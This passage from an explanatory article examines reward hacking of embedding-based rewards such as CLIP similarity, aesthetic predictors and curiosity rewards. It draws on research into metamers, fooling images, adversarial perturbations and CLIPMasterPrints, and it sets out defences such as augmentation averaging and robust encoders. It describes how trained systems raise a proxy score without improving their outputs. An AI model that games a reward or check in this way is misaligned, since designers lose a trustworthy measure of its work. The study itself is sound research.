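# Reward hacking of embedding-similarity and learned-representation rewards

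## How a network's activations are turned into a reward

Training by reward means adjusting an AI system so that its outputs earn a higher score. The score can come from a count, such as points in a video game, or from a check, such as whether a program passes its tests. It can also come from a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally when given an input. Researchers have trained image generators, language models and game-playing agents on activation-based rewards. The trained systems often raise the score without producing what the designers wanted it to measure, a failure known as reward hacking.

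In a typical case, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports training two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The generator produced an image for each caption, and a separate network, CLIP, scored how well the two matched. This score was the reward. Stable Diffusion 1.5's average score rose from 0.2250 to 0.3431 after 300 rounds of training, and the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's rose from 0.2275 to 0.3029. These scores measure agreement between two lists of numbers that CLIP computes. We need to know something about what those lists are to tell whether the images also fit their captions better.

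### Encoders, embeddings and cosine similarity

An encoder is a trained network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. One can treat the embedding as a point, or as a direction from the origin, in a space with one dimension per number. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose an encoder gives a photograph of a dog the embedding (3, 4), the caption "a dog" the embedding (4, 3) and the caption "a tax form" the embedding (4, −3). Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. To compute it, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the two lengths:

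cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

All three embeddings have length 5. The photograph and "a dog" score (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The photograph and "a tax form" score (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0, a right angle. Embeddings pointing in opposite directions would score −1. Doubling the photograph's embedding to (6, 8) changes neither score, because the score depends only on direction.

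The CLIP score is this same quantity, computed between CLIP's embeddings of an image and a caption. Some researchers rescale it. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026), for example, reports it multiplied by 100, so a score of 34 there would be 0.34 in a paper that doesn't rescale.

Training, not the formula, places a photograph of a dog near the word "dog". Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP by collecting 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and training an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. This gives N similarities for true pairs and N² − N for wrong ones. Training adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs score higher and the wrong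 pairs lower. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so each step included more than a billion wrong pairings.

In more detail, the method multiplies each similarity s by a learned factor k and converts the results into probabilities. The probability that caption j belongs to image i is

p(j | i) = exp(k·s_ij) / Σ_m exp(k·s_im)

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true caption, averaged with the same quantity for picking the true image given a caption. Radford and colleagues capped k at 100. At the cap, a lead of only 0.05 in cosine similarity makes one caption e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as another. This is why small differences in CLIP score matter. The rise from 0.2250 to 0.3431 narrows the angle only from about 77 degrees to about 70, yet by CLIP's own yardstick it is very large.

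### Three formulas

Most rewards computed from activations take one of three forms. Below, f is the encoder and x is the output of the system being trained.

Similarity to a target is the form in the Stable Diffusion case:

r = cos(f(x), f(t))

The target t may be a caption, a reference answer or another image. With CLIP, f is the image encoder for images and the text encoder for text.

A learned readout replaces the target with a small model h, which somebody has fitted to labelled examples:

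r = h(f(x))

The best-known example is an aesthetic predictor from LAION, an organisation that publishes open image datasets. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used it as a reward for Stable Diffusion. The predictor is a linear model on CLIP embeddings. It multiplies each number in an image's embedding by a fixed weight and adds the results to predict how people would rate the image from 1 to 10. The weights come from 176,000 human ratings. Anything the embedding leaves out about the image cannot affect the score. A probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as falsehood from a language model's activations, has the same form.

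Prediction error pays for being wrong:

r = ‖g(s) − f(s′)‖²

A game-playing agent observes s, takes an action, and then observes s′. A network g predicts the embedding of s′ from s and the action, and the reward is the squared error of that prediction. If g predicts (3, 4) and the actual embedding is (3, 1), the reward is 3² = 9. Since g keeps learning from what the agent encounters, familiar places become predictable and stop producing reward, which pushes the agent toward new ones. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. Even when the encoder was a random network that was never trained, the agents collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 70% of the Atari games. With an encoder that learned during the agents' training, they did so in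 75%.

### Two ways to train a policy

The policy is the system that trains on the reward. It assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state. In a game, the actions are moves. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

Image generators fit the definition less obviously. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. For each step, Black and colleagues define the state as the caption, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action as the next, slightly cleaner image. The model receives a reward only after the last step.

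One way to train such a policy is by trial and reward, or reinforcement learning. The generator produces a batch of images, the reward function scores them, and training makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable. For a finished image x₀ made from caption c, the direction of the update is the average over many images of

r(x₀, c) · Σ_t ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

where ∇ log p is the change in the generator's weights that would make a given step more likely. The reward enters only as a number, so the method works for any score at all. Black and colleagues also used it to shrink the size of the image file after compression.

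When a neural network computes the reward, an image generator can be trained on it more directly than by reinforcement learning. The gradient of the score is passed back through the reward network to the image's pixels, then through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* and maximised LAION aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than the reinforcement learning of Black and colleagues. Passing the gradient through only the last of 50 denoising steps used compute most efficiently. They argue that reinforcement learning discards useful information when a gradient is available. The method is harder to apply to text because choosing a token is a discrete step that no gradient passes through, and language models mostly learn from external scores by reinforcement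 learning.

This speed had a drawback in the aesthetic experiment, where the images improved at first and then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture. Clark and colleagues also used the same method to produce adversarial inputs, which a network scores highly although a person sees no reason for the score.

### Where the activations come from

With CLIP, the activations come from a separate network whose weights are frozen while the policy trains. A given image and caption therefore earn the same reward throughout training, and the policy can affect the score only through the images it produces.

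A frozen copy of the policy can also supply the activations. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, trained the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct its own false claims. Small readouts graded each correction using the original model's activations as it processed the trained model's text. Changes to the trained model's own activations could therefore affect the reward only through the text it wrote.

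That barrier disappears when the target is the policy's own changing activations. In *Right Makes Might*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had language models answer each mathematics problem several times and took the last-layer activations from just before each correct answer. Those activations already had a cosine similarity of about 0.84 with one another, and gradient training raised it further. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.2% accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.0% using the ordinary training method alone. In principle, a policy can satisfy such a target by rearranging its activations without changing its answers. The experiment left little room for this because an automatic checker decided which answers counted as correct and the similarity term had a weight of only 0.001. The result is good evidence that the term helps as a supplement, but weak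 evidence about what would happen if it were the whole reward.

### Why use such rewards

The most obvious reason to compute a reward from activations is that it costs less. In the Goodfire experiment, the alternative to a readout was a larger language model with web search, which had also supplied the labels for fitting the readouts. Prasad and colleagues estimated that grading a correction from activations costs about one ninetieth as much as using the larger model.

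Another advantage is that the signal is graded. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, a right-or-wrong reward gives them all zero and doesn't show which was closest. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, faced this problem with models that reason worse about spoken questions than about written ones. To the reward for a correct answer, they added two measures of similarity between the model's response to the spoken question and a correct response to the written version. One compares the current policy's own activations, layer by layer, and the other compares the finished texts using a separate embedding model. Both still vary when every answer to the spoken question is wrong, so the model can still learn from those attempts.

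People also don't have to label each output. The aesthetic predictor learned from 176,000 human ratings, and CLIP learned from 400 million images with captions that people had already written. Once trained, these networks can score as many outputs as needed. Rewards based on prediction error don't require human ratings or captions at all.

### Reward hacking

These rewards are useful only if a higher score means a better output, and it may not. *FASTER* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which uses a reward to edit images, points out that a score for how well an image matches a text can rise without the requested edit taking place. For example, the score may rise after a request to add sunglasses to a portrait even if no sunglasses appear. The method therefore includes a separate editing term.

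Reward hacking means raising the proxy (the reward that training uses) while the true reward (what the designers want) stays the same or falls. The proxy goes up both when the policy improves and when it cheats, so someone has to judge the outputs by another standard to detect hacking.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. Very few proxies meet this condition. If any policy is allowed, including random mixtures of behaviour, then apart from trivial cases only a rescaled copy of the true reward meets it, and a designer with such a copy would not need a proxy.

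Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask for less. They start from a base policy, typically the model before reward training. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, which rules out scores that never had anything to do with the goal. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy yields a policy π that does worse than the base policy on the true reward R:

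J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

where J is the average reward a policy earns. Their example is traffic control. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive the way people usually drive, and it can stop being one when a policy optimises speed for its own sake. *GARDO* (2025) carries the inequality over to image generators. The base policy also anchors the KL penalty, a cost that many training runs add for drifting away from the starting model.

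The inequality is stricter than everyday usage. The missing sunglasses would count as hacking under it only if the edited picture were worse than the original, whereas most people who work with image generators would call it a hack if an edit raised the score a lot without improving the picture.

Both versions depend on someone specifying the goal. Liang and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion on GenEval, an automatic test of whether the requested objects are present and correctly arranged. The model produced the right objects, but the backgrounds became sparse or disappeared. The training succeeded if the goal was only to get the objects right, but it made the images worse as pictures. Adding a reward modelled on human preferences brought back richer scenes. A second automatic score of this sort is a convenient check, but it is also a proxy, and a policy trained on it can exploit it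 too.

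## Why the score can rise when the content does not

A score computed from activations can rise without any improvement in content for two reasons. First, an encoder gives nearly the same embedding to many very different inputs, so a reward computed from the embedding alone scores them nearly the same. Second, the search for a higher score leads to inputs unlike any in the encoder's training data, and training did not determine what the encoder should output for them. Researchers had documented both problems in image classifiers years before anyone trained an image generator on a CLIP score.

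### Many inputs share one embedding

Some of this sharing is the purpose of an encoder. A photograph of a dog should keep roughly the same embedding when the dog moves a little to the left or the light changes. But the encoder discards far more than position and lighting, and counting the numbers involved gives an idea of how much. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, examined a CLIP-type encoder that turns such an image into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Close to any given image x, an encoder like this behaves almost linearly:

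f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

Here δ is the change to the image, and J is a matrix of 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns that gives how strongly each number in the embedding responds to each pixel value. Because J has more columns than rows, there are at least 150,528 − 1,024 = 149,504 linearly independent directions δ for which Jδ = 0. Changing the image along any of them does not change the embedding, as long as the linear approximation holds.

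A reward discards even more information, because cosine similarity with a caption reduces the 1,024 numbers to one, as does a linear aesthetic predictor. So near a given image, all but one of the 150,528 independent directions leave the score unchanged.

Counting proves that such images exist, but they might all look alike to a person. Salman and colleagues searched for ones that look different. They repeatedly adjusted the pixels of one image to bring its embedding closer to that of an unrelated image. After 3,000 to 25,000 steps, depending on the step size, the embeddings nearly matched, and the changes to the picture were too small to notice. A classifier built on the encoder then labelled pictures of cats as a racing car, a panda and a zebra. A reward for similarity to the racing car's embedding would have given the altered cat picture a nearly perfect score. The procedure worked on every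 image they tried, on several other encoders, and even when it started from random noise.

These are near matches, and for text the difference between near and exact matters. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025) proves that, under some conditions, no two texts produce exactly the same activations in a language model. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that GPT-2 meets all the conditions. The counting argument for images does not apply to text, because text is made of separate tokens and cannot change by tiny amounts. Still, the theorem gives a reward little protection, because it covers the whole table of last-layer activations, with one row per token, and sets no minimum distance between the tables of two unrelated texts. Once a reward has compressed a table to a single number, very different texts can share a score.

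### What matched inputs look like to people

A careful test of what encoders discard comes from neuroscience. Metamers are physically different stimuli that look or sound identical to a person, such as two mixtures of light that appear as the same yellow. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) built the equivalent for networks, inputs that produce nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound.

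The researchers began with 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as dog, chair and truck. For each photograph, they started with an image of noise and adjusted its pixels over 24,000 gradient steps, with the network frozen, until it produced nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as the photograph did. They kept the result only if the match was far closer than the match between random pairs of images and the network assigned both images to the same category. Participants then saw each image for 300 milliseconds and picked one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. About 20 people took part in each experiment.

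People recognised metamers matched at early layers fairly well. They did little better than chance on metamers matched at the last layers, many of which looked like noise, although the networks classified these as reliably as the originals. This held for five standard object-recognition networks, for five more trained on larger datasets (for which Feather and colleagues cite the CLIP paper), and for networks trained without category labels. Speech networks showed the same pattern when listeners had to choose from 793 words.

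Embeddings come from these late layers. If the dog photograph's embedding were the target, a noise-like metamer of the photograph would have a similarity close to 1. The experiment shows that unrecognisable images can score highly and that ordinary gradient steps can find them. It is weaker evidence about where a particular policy will end up, because the search began from noise and nothing pulled it towards natural pictures, whereas an image generator already produces pictures when optimisation starts.

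Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Like people, the other networks mostly failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard network, so a good part of what a network is insensitive to is specific to that network. This suggests that matching several networks at once should help, and *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that it can. Late-layer metamers of single networks were unrecognisable, but a search that switched between networks every few steps could produce natural-looking, recognisable images.

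### How tiny changes add up

A metamer is an input that differs greatly from the original but produces the same activations. Encoders also fail in the opposite way, when a change too small to see changes the score a lot.

Let s(x) be the score of an image, and let g_i be its gradient at pixel value i, meaning how fast the score rises as that value rises. For a small change δ,

s(x + δ) − s(x) ≈ Σ g_i δ_i

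Suppose no pixel value may change by more than e. The best strategy is to raise every value whose gradient is positive by e and lower every value whose gradient is negative by e. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the gain is

e · Σ |g_i|

On a scale from 0 to 1 for the 150,528 pixel values from before, e = 1/255 is a single brightness step in an ordinary image file. If every gradient has size 0.0002, a figure chosen only for illustration, the gain is 150,528 × 0.0002 / 255, or about 0.118.

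If every value changes by the same amount but the signs are random, most of the terms cancel. A sum of n random signs typically has size √n instead of n, so the score moves up or down by about √150,528 × 0.0002 / 255, or 0.0003. The aligned change moves the score √150,528, or about 388, times as far. Someone who tested this score by adding random noise to images would wrongly conclude that it was very stable.

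A gain of 0.118 happens to equal the rise in CLIP score that Liang, Zhang and Yang reported for Stable Diffusion 1.5. If gradients of this size are realistic, a rise that large could occur without any visible change, though the match is not evidence that their gain came about this way.

In the encoder that Salman and colleagues studied, directions found by following the gradient changed the embedding about 100 times as fast as random directions did, and about 10,000 times as fast as directions in which the embedding should stay constant. The factor of 100 is consistent with the linear explanation. For an embedding of 1,024 numbers, the most sensitive direction should change the embedding between 12 and 388 times as fast as a random one. The factor is 12 if the encoder responds equally to 1,024 directions and 388 if it responds to only one.

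Larger images increase the gain available at the same e, and *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) explains why. Networks conventionally start training with random weights whose variance is one divided by the number of inputs to the neuron. With d inputs, a typical weight has size about 1/√d, so the absolute weights of one neuron add up to about d/√d = √d. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples d, which doubles the available gain. The paper proves that this growth holds at the start of training for a wide class of networks, almost regardless of design. In its experiments, the growth persisted after training and faded only with a strong penalty on large gradients.

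Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that the fault must lie in the networks, because a sharper photograph should make an object easier to identify. They were responding to researchers who blamed the data and argued that high-dimensional classification is inherently fragile. For images, the networks do seem to be at fault, since people have no such difficulty. The theory concerns the gradients of a classifier's training loss, but the same reasoning from gradients to gain applies to any differentiable score.

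### Inputs unlike the training data

The formula describes one small step away from an ordinary image, but training on a reward takes many steps, which can lead far outside the encoder's training data.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed that a classifier can be almost certain that an image contains something that isn't there. They evolved images by repeatedly mutating them and keeping any that beat the previous record for the classifier's confidence in some category. On a network that recognised handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced images that looked like television static but were classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

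A network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations of evolution, the median confidence was only 21.59%, though images for 45 categories reached 99% or more. When a small formula-like network drew the images, which made symmetry and repeated patterns easy to produce, median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the level for real photographs. People could not name the objects, but often saw the connection once they knew the label. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the confidence slightly, so the extra copies had been raising the score.

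Evolution used only the score, without gradients, and reinforcement learning also uses only the score from a reward. Hiding a reward network's gradients from the policy therefore does not guarantee protection against this kind of exploitation.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the result to the boundaries a classifier learns between categories. These boundaries divide the whole space of possible images, including vast regions that contain no photographs. An image deep inside the "starfish" region gets high confidence even if it is far from any image of a real starfish. CLIP has the same problem because its training loss includes no term for how plausible the image itself is. The problem is more direct for prediction-error rewards, because they reward unfamiliar inputs.

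Adding the fooling images to the training data under their own label did not fix the digit network. After 15 rounds of retraining, evolution still found new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On the photograph network, median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures drawn by the same kind of formula into the "fooling" category. It had learned to detect a style of drawing, which would help little against an optimiser that produced images in another style.

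The same problem arises in feature visualization, a method for seeing what a network has learned. It starts from noise and follows the gradient to make one neuron, or one group of neurons, as active as possible. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports that without constraints, this produces an image full of fine, meaningless texture to which the network responds strongly. With enough steps, some of what the neuron detects also appears, but the texture dominates. The paper traces part of the texture to layers that shrink the image, which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradients.

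Recognisable pictures required added constraints. One approach penalises fine detail directly, but this also removes real edges. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns robust to these changes can build up. The strongest constraint restricts the search to images that a separate generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic results, but Olah and colleagues warn that it becomes hard to tell what came from the network under study and what from the generator.

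When reward training begins, a text-to-image model's earlier training still limits it to plausible pictures, which is why early gains in score often come with real improvement. Reward training then changes the model's weights and gradually removes this limit, which makes the score a less reliable measure of quality.

### Blind spots or real features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that many of the exploitable directions are real patterns in photographs rather than defects. These patterns help predict what a picture shows, but people do not use them.

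Their definition takes a feature to be any function f that turns an image into a number, and y to be the correct label, +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it goes with the label on average, so that E[y·f(x)] is above zero. It is robustly useful if this stays true after an adversary has made the worst small change to every image:

E[ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition. Ordinary training rewards usefulness alone, so a network picks up both sorts.

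To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues imperceptibly altered each photograph in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories, so that a trained network put it in a different category. They then relabelled each photograph with that wrong category, so the new dataset looked mislabelled to a person. A fresh network trained on this dataset scored 63.3% on normal, correctly labelled photographs, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for guessing. The alterations were the only useful link between images and labels in the new dataset, so they must have carried information that holds for real photographs.

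The alterations might have let a little visible information through, so a stricter version gives each category a fixed wrong label, as if every dog were labeled a cat. Anything the network learned from visible content would then lower its test score. It still scored 43.7%. On a subset of the larger ImageNet collection, the network scored 87.9% with the original version and 64.4% with the stricter one.

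This is strong evidence that some of the invisible signal is real, but it does not make the reward reliable. A faint texture may well accompany dogs in photographs, but once an optimiser adds that texture to a picture with no dog in it, the texture no longer indicates the dog that the designer wanted.

The dispute does affect how useful a second encoder is as a check. If the exploited patterns are real, another encoder trained on similar photographs will have learned many of them, and an image that fools one will tend to fool the other. Blind spots peculiar to one set of weights should not transfer. The measurements suggest a mixture of the two. Nguyen and colleagues found that images evolved against one photograph network got the same top label from a second network about 64% of the time when the designs were identical, and 17% to 21% of the time when they differed. Evolving images against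 the average confidence of three networks made fooling harder, but still produced images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 categories.

Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the patterns are not features in the full sense, because if they were, networks should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that some adversarial inputs do not use these patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such inputs "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights, and distinguishes them from inputs that exploit predictive patterns.

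A third explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. If 20 unrelated features each overlap the "dog" direction by 0.05, turning them all on at once adds as much to the dog reading as a dog would, since 20 × 0.05 = 1. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that changing the amount of superposition in toy networks changed their robustness, and vice versa. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they showed only that training for robustness altered superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links vulnerability to this overlap, using toy models and public datasets. The mechanism is plausible, but the causal evidence still comes mainly from toy models.

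### What adversarial training changes

One possible remedy for small aligned changes is to train the encoder on them. Adversarial training searches for the worst small change to each training image, then adjusts the network to give the right output despite that change. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, for small changes capped at e per pixel, a common version of this method amounts to penalising Σ|g_i|. This is the sum that sets the gain in the derivation above, but here the gradients are those of the training loss.

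Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, applied the idea to CLIP. One of their methods adjusts the image encoder f to reduce

max over allowed δ of ‖f_orig(x) − f(x + δ)‖²

where f_orig is the original encoder and no pixel value may change by more than 4/255. The new encoder must give an altered image almost the embedding that the old one gave the unaltered image. Captions need no new embeddings, so the result can replace ordinary CLIP directly.

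In their most telling test for rewards, an unconstrained optimiser starts from a plain grey image and changes its pixels to maximise a similarity reward, the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and that of a photograph. This produces noise with ordinary CLIP, but the photograph's content appears when robust CLIP is used.

Robust CLIP also matched human judgments of similarity more closely. When people chose which of two images was closer to a third, one version of CLIP matched their choices 85.1% of the time before the extra training and 90.6% after it. When an attacker altered the reference image by up to 4/255 per pixel value, ordinary CLIP fell to 0% and robust CLIP to 71.5%. On a second dataset, of distorted image patches, robust CLIP scored only 19.3% under the same attack. Large enough changes defeated it completely, and a policy in training is not limited to changes of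 4/255. The robust encoders also classified ordinary images less accurately, so a reward based on them is worse at recognising what a picture shows.

The metamer experiments also showed a benefit from adversarial training. Both people and other networks recognised late-layer metamers from adversarially trained networks much more often than those from standard ones. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect. But metamers from every network that Feather and colleagues tested were still harder to recognise than natural images.

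Across 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a network's robustness and how recognisable its metamers were. They compared two other networks made robust by design changes instead of adversarial training. Both resisted small attacks equally well, but people recognised one network's metamers far more often than the other's.

An encoder that resists small attacks gives similar outputs for images that look the same to a person. A reward also requires that images with similar outputs look the same to a person, which this resistance doesn't ensure. Anyone choosing an encoder for a reward should therefore also start from a blank or noisy image, maximise the reward score, and inspect the result.

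## CLIP similarity as a reward for images

The simplest way to use a CLIP score as a reward requires no training. An optimiser keeps CLIP frozen and changes a picture until its score against a caption is high. Because no network's weights change, a result that looks wrong must come from the score or from how the optimiser searches. The next section covers generators whose weights do change.

### The formula and its usual range

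Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, wanted to grade machine-written captions of photographs without needing human captions to compare them with. Their formula is

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 · max(cos(c, v), 0)

where v is CLIP's embedding of the image and c its embedding of the caption, with the words "A photo depicts" put in front. Taking the maximum with 0 is only a precaution, because they never saw a negative cosine. The raw values they saw ran from about 0 to about 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. The factor suits only the version of CLIP they used. Some later papers, FASTER among them, report the raw cosine under the same name, and all the scores below are raw cosines.

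A correct caption therefore scores far below 1. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) scored ten famous paintings against their titles. Each painting scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with its own title and between 0.03 and 0.20 with the others. An image of random noise scored 0.12 to 0.18, often higher than a painting with the wrong title. The gap between noise and a correct match is therefore only about 0.15, and very few ordinary pictures score above 0.4.

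Within that narrow range, the score works well for its original purpose. Hessel and colleagues found that its rank correlation with expert ratings of captions was 0.512, against 0.501 for the best earlier measure, which needed human captions. On 250 private photographs that had never been online, each with two machine captions, CLIPScore picked the caption that most raters preferred 86% of the time, and human agreement was 93%. In these tests, though, the images were ordinary photographs and nobody had adjusted anything to raise the score, and neither is true of an image under optimisation.

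### A dog that stays a dog

In 2021, people made pictures from text by pairing CLIP with a ready-made image generator, but the results were often poor. Liu, Gong and colleagues ran two small experiments in *FuseDream* (2021) to find out why.

The first started with a natural photograph and applied the aligned change described in the previous section, moving every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the score. After one step, the picture looked almost identical to the original but had a much higher CLIP score.

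The second experiment should have been safer. Liu and colleagues did not touch the pixels. They used BigGAN, a generator trained on photographs in 1,000 categories, which turns a list of numbers ξ into a picture g(ξ), and they searched for

max over ξ of cos(f(g(ξ)), t)

with t the embedding of "A photo of a cat". Every candidate was a picture that BigGAN could draw, so pixel static was largely out of reach. They started from numbers that produced a dog. The score went up as intended, but the picture remained a dog with slightly different colours.

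Their remedy was to score many altered copies of the picture and take the average:

s_aug(x) = average over random A of cos(f(A(x)), t)

Here A recolours, shifts or resizes the picture, or blanks out part of it. Starting from the same image of a dog, the search now quickly reached a white cat, which BigGAN had already been able to draw.

Averaging the copies' scores helps because it also averages their gradients with respect to the original picture. A change that makes the animal more cat-like raises the score of nearly every copy, so the gradients favouring it add up. A faint texture tuned to the exact pixel grid stops working once the picture has moved a few pixels, so the gradients favouring such textures differ from copy to copy and mostly cancel. With K copies, the shared part of the average keeps its full size, while unrelated parts shrink to about 1/√K of their original size, or 18%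 for 32 copies. The alterations reduce CLIP's accuracy only slightly, since its training images already varied in colour, position and framing.

Raising the averaged score also raised the plain score by a similar amount, but raising the plain score did not raise the averaged one. This suggests that any optimised picture can be checked easily by shifting and recolouring it at random and scoring it again. If the gain disappears, it did not come from the content. A gain that remains may still not reflect the content, because some faults survive every shift. For the caption "An elephant on top of a roof", Liu and colleagues pasted one generated picture onto another and optimised the combination. Optimising the averaged score alone left a visible seam around the elephant. Adding a separate penalty removed the seam, and the score stayed about the same.

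Even with averaging, a search from a single starting point tended to get stuck, so Liu and colleagues drew 10,000 random starting points, kept at most about 15 of the best, and optimised a mixture of them.

### The missing sunglasses

Zhou and colleagues reported a similar failure in October 2026 with Stable Diffusion 3, a much better generator than BigGAN. They tried to add sunglasses to a picture with their editing method. Optimising the CLIP score raised it from 0.223 to 0.356 but added no sunglasses. An edit guided by a different signal did add them, but its CLIP score was only 0.271.

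Choosing between the two edits by CLIP score would select the failed one. The successful edit scored about as high as a famous painting does with its own title, while the failed edit scored higher than any of the ten paintings. The comparison is loose because the captions and exact CLIP versions differ, but a score well above the usual range for correct matches is a reason to inspect the image.

This is a single example, and the wider results are less clear. Across 300 requests for facial edits, optimising the CLIP score with FASTER gave an average score of 0.354, compared with 0.265 for the best competing method. Two networks modelled on human preferences also scored the edits. One ranked FASTER first of seven methods and the other ranked it sixth, although the second network's scores were all close together. Some of the gain in CLIP score probably reflected better edits.

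The signal that did produce sunglasses came from Stable Diffusion 3 itself. The method adds noise to the candidate picture and compares how probable the noisy version is under two descriptions, one with sunglasses and one without:

E = average of log [ p(noisy picture | with) / p(noisy picture | without) ]

In a trial on a picture of a puppy, low noise tended to produce small local artefacts and no sunglasses, while fairly high noise produced the clearest sunglasses. A likely reason is that heavy noise hides fine texture, so only changes to larger shapes can affect the similarity score.

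### One picture for many captions

In the examples so far the optimiser cheated on one caption at a time. Freiberger and colleagues looked for a single image that would score highly on a whole list of unrelated captions. They maximised the lowest of its scores:

max over x of min over k of cos(f(x), t_k)

The researchers called these fooling images CLIPMasterPrints and found them in three ways. The first search followed the gradient from random pixels. The second started from an existing picture and changed each pixel value by at most 15 out of 255. The third used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients, to search the inputs of an image decoder taken from Stable Diffusion. Besides the ten painting titles, the researchers targeted 25 categories of ImageNet photographs and counted how many real photographs of each category the fooling image outscored.

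| Search by Freiberger and colleagues | Score on each of the ten titles | Photographs outscored, 25 targeted categories | Photographs outscored, 975 other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, from random pixels | 0.54–0.55 | 99.9% | 87.3% |
| Gradient, from an existing picture | 0.45–0.49 | 99.8% | 88.6% |
| Evolution, through a decoder | 0.32–0.38 | 97.9% | 74.0% |

The last column is the most surprising, because nobody had optimised for those 975 categories. Freiberger and colleagues think that optimising for some captions also raises the scores of captions related in meaning. To test this, they targeted half of the terms under "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument". The untargeted half scored only slightly lower than the targeted half.

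Geometry explains part of how one image can match so much. Suppose ten captions had embeddings at right angles to one another. The direction equally close to all ten has a cosine of 1/√10, or 0.316, with each, which is already as good as a painting with its own title. Real captions are not at right angles. If their average cosine with one another is ρ, the figure becomes

√((1 + 9ρ) / 10)

and ρ = 0.225 is enough to reach 0.55. Ordinary pictures don't get there, because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the space, a separation known as the modality gap. An optimiser can leave the region that ordinary pictures occupy.

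Freiberger and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by shifting all image embeddings and all text embeddings towards each other. Their existing fooling images then outscored only 1% to 3% of the photographs in the targeted categories, but new images optimised against the shifted encoder still outscored 39% to 63%. Only the second result matters for a reward, because an optimiser always works against whichever encoder supplies the score. Two newer models related to CLIP, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable.

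The fooling pattern spans the whole image, and cropping the image or covering part of it weakens the effect. Averaging the CLIP similarity over cropped copies should therefore make fooling images harder to find.

### Written words

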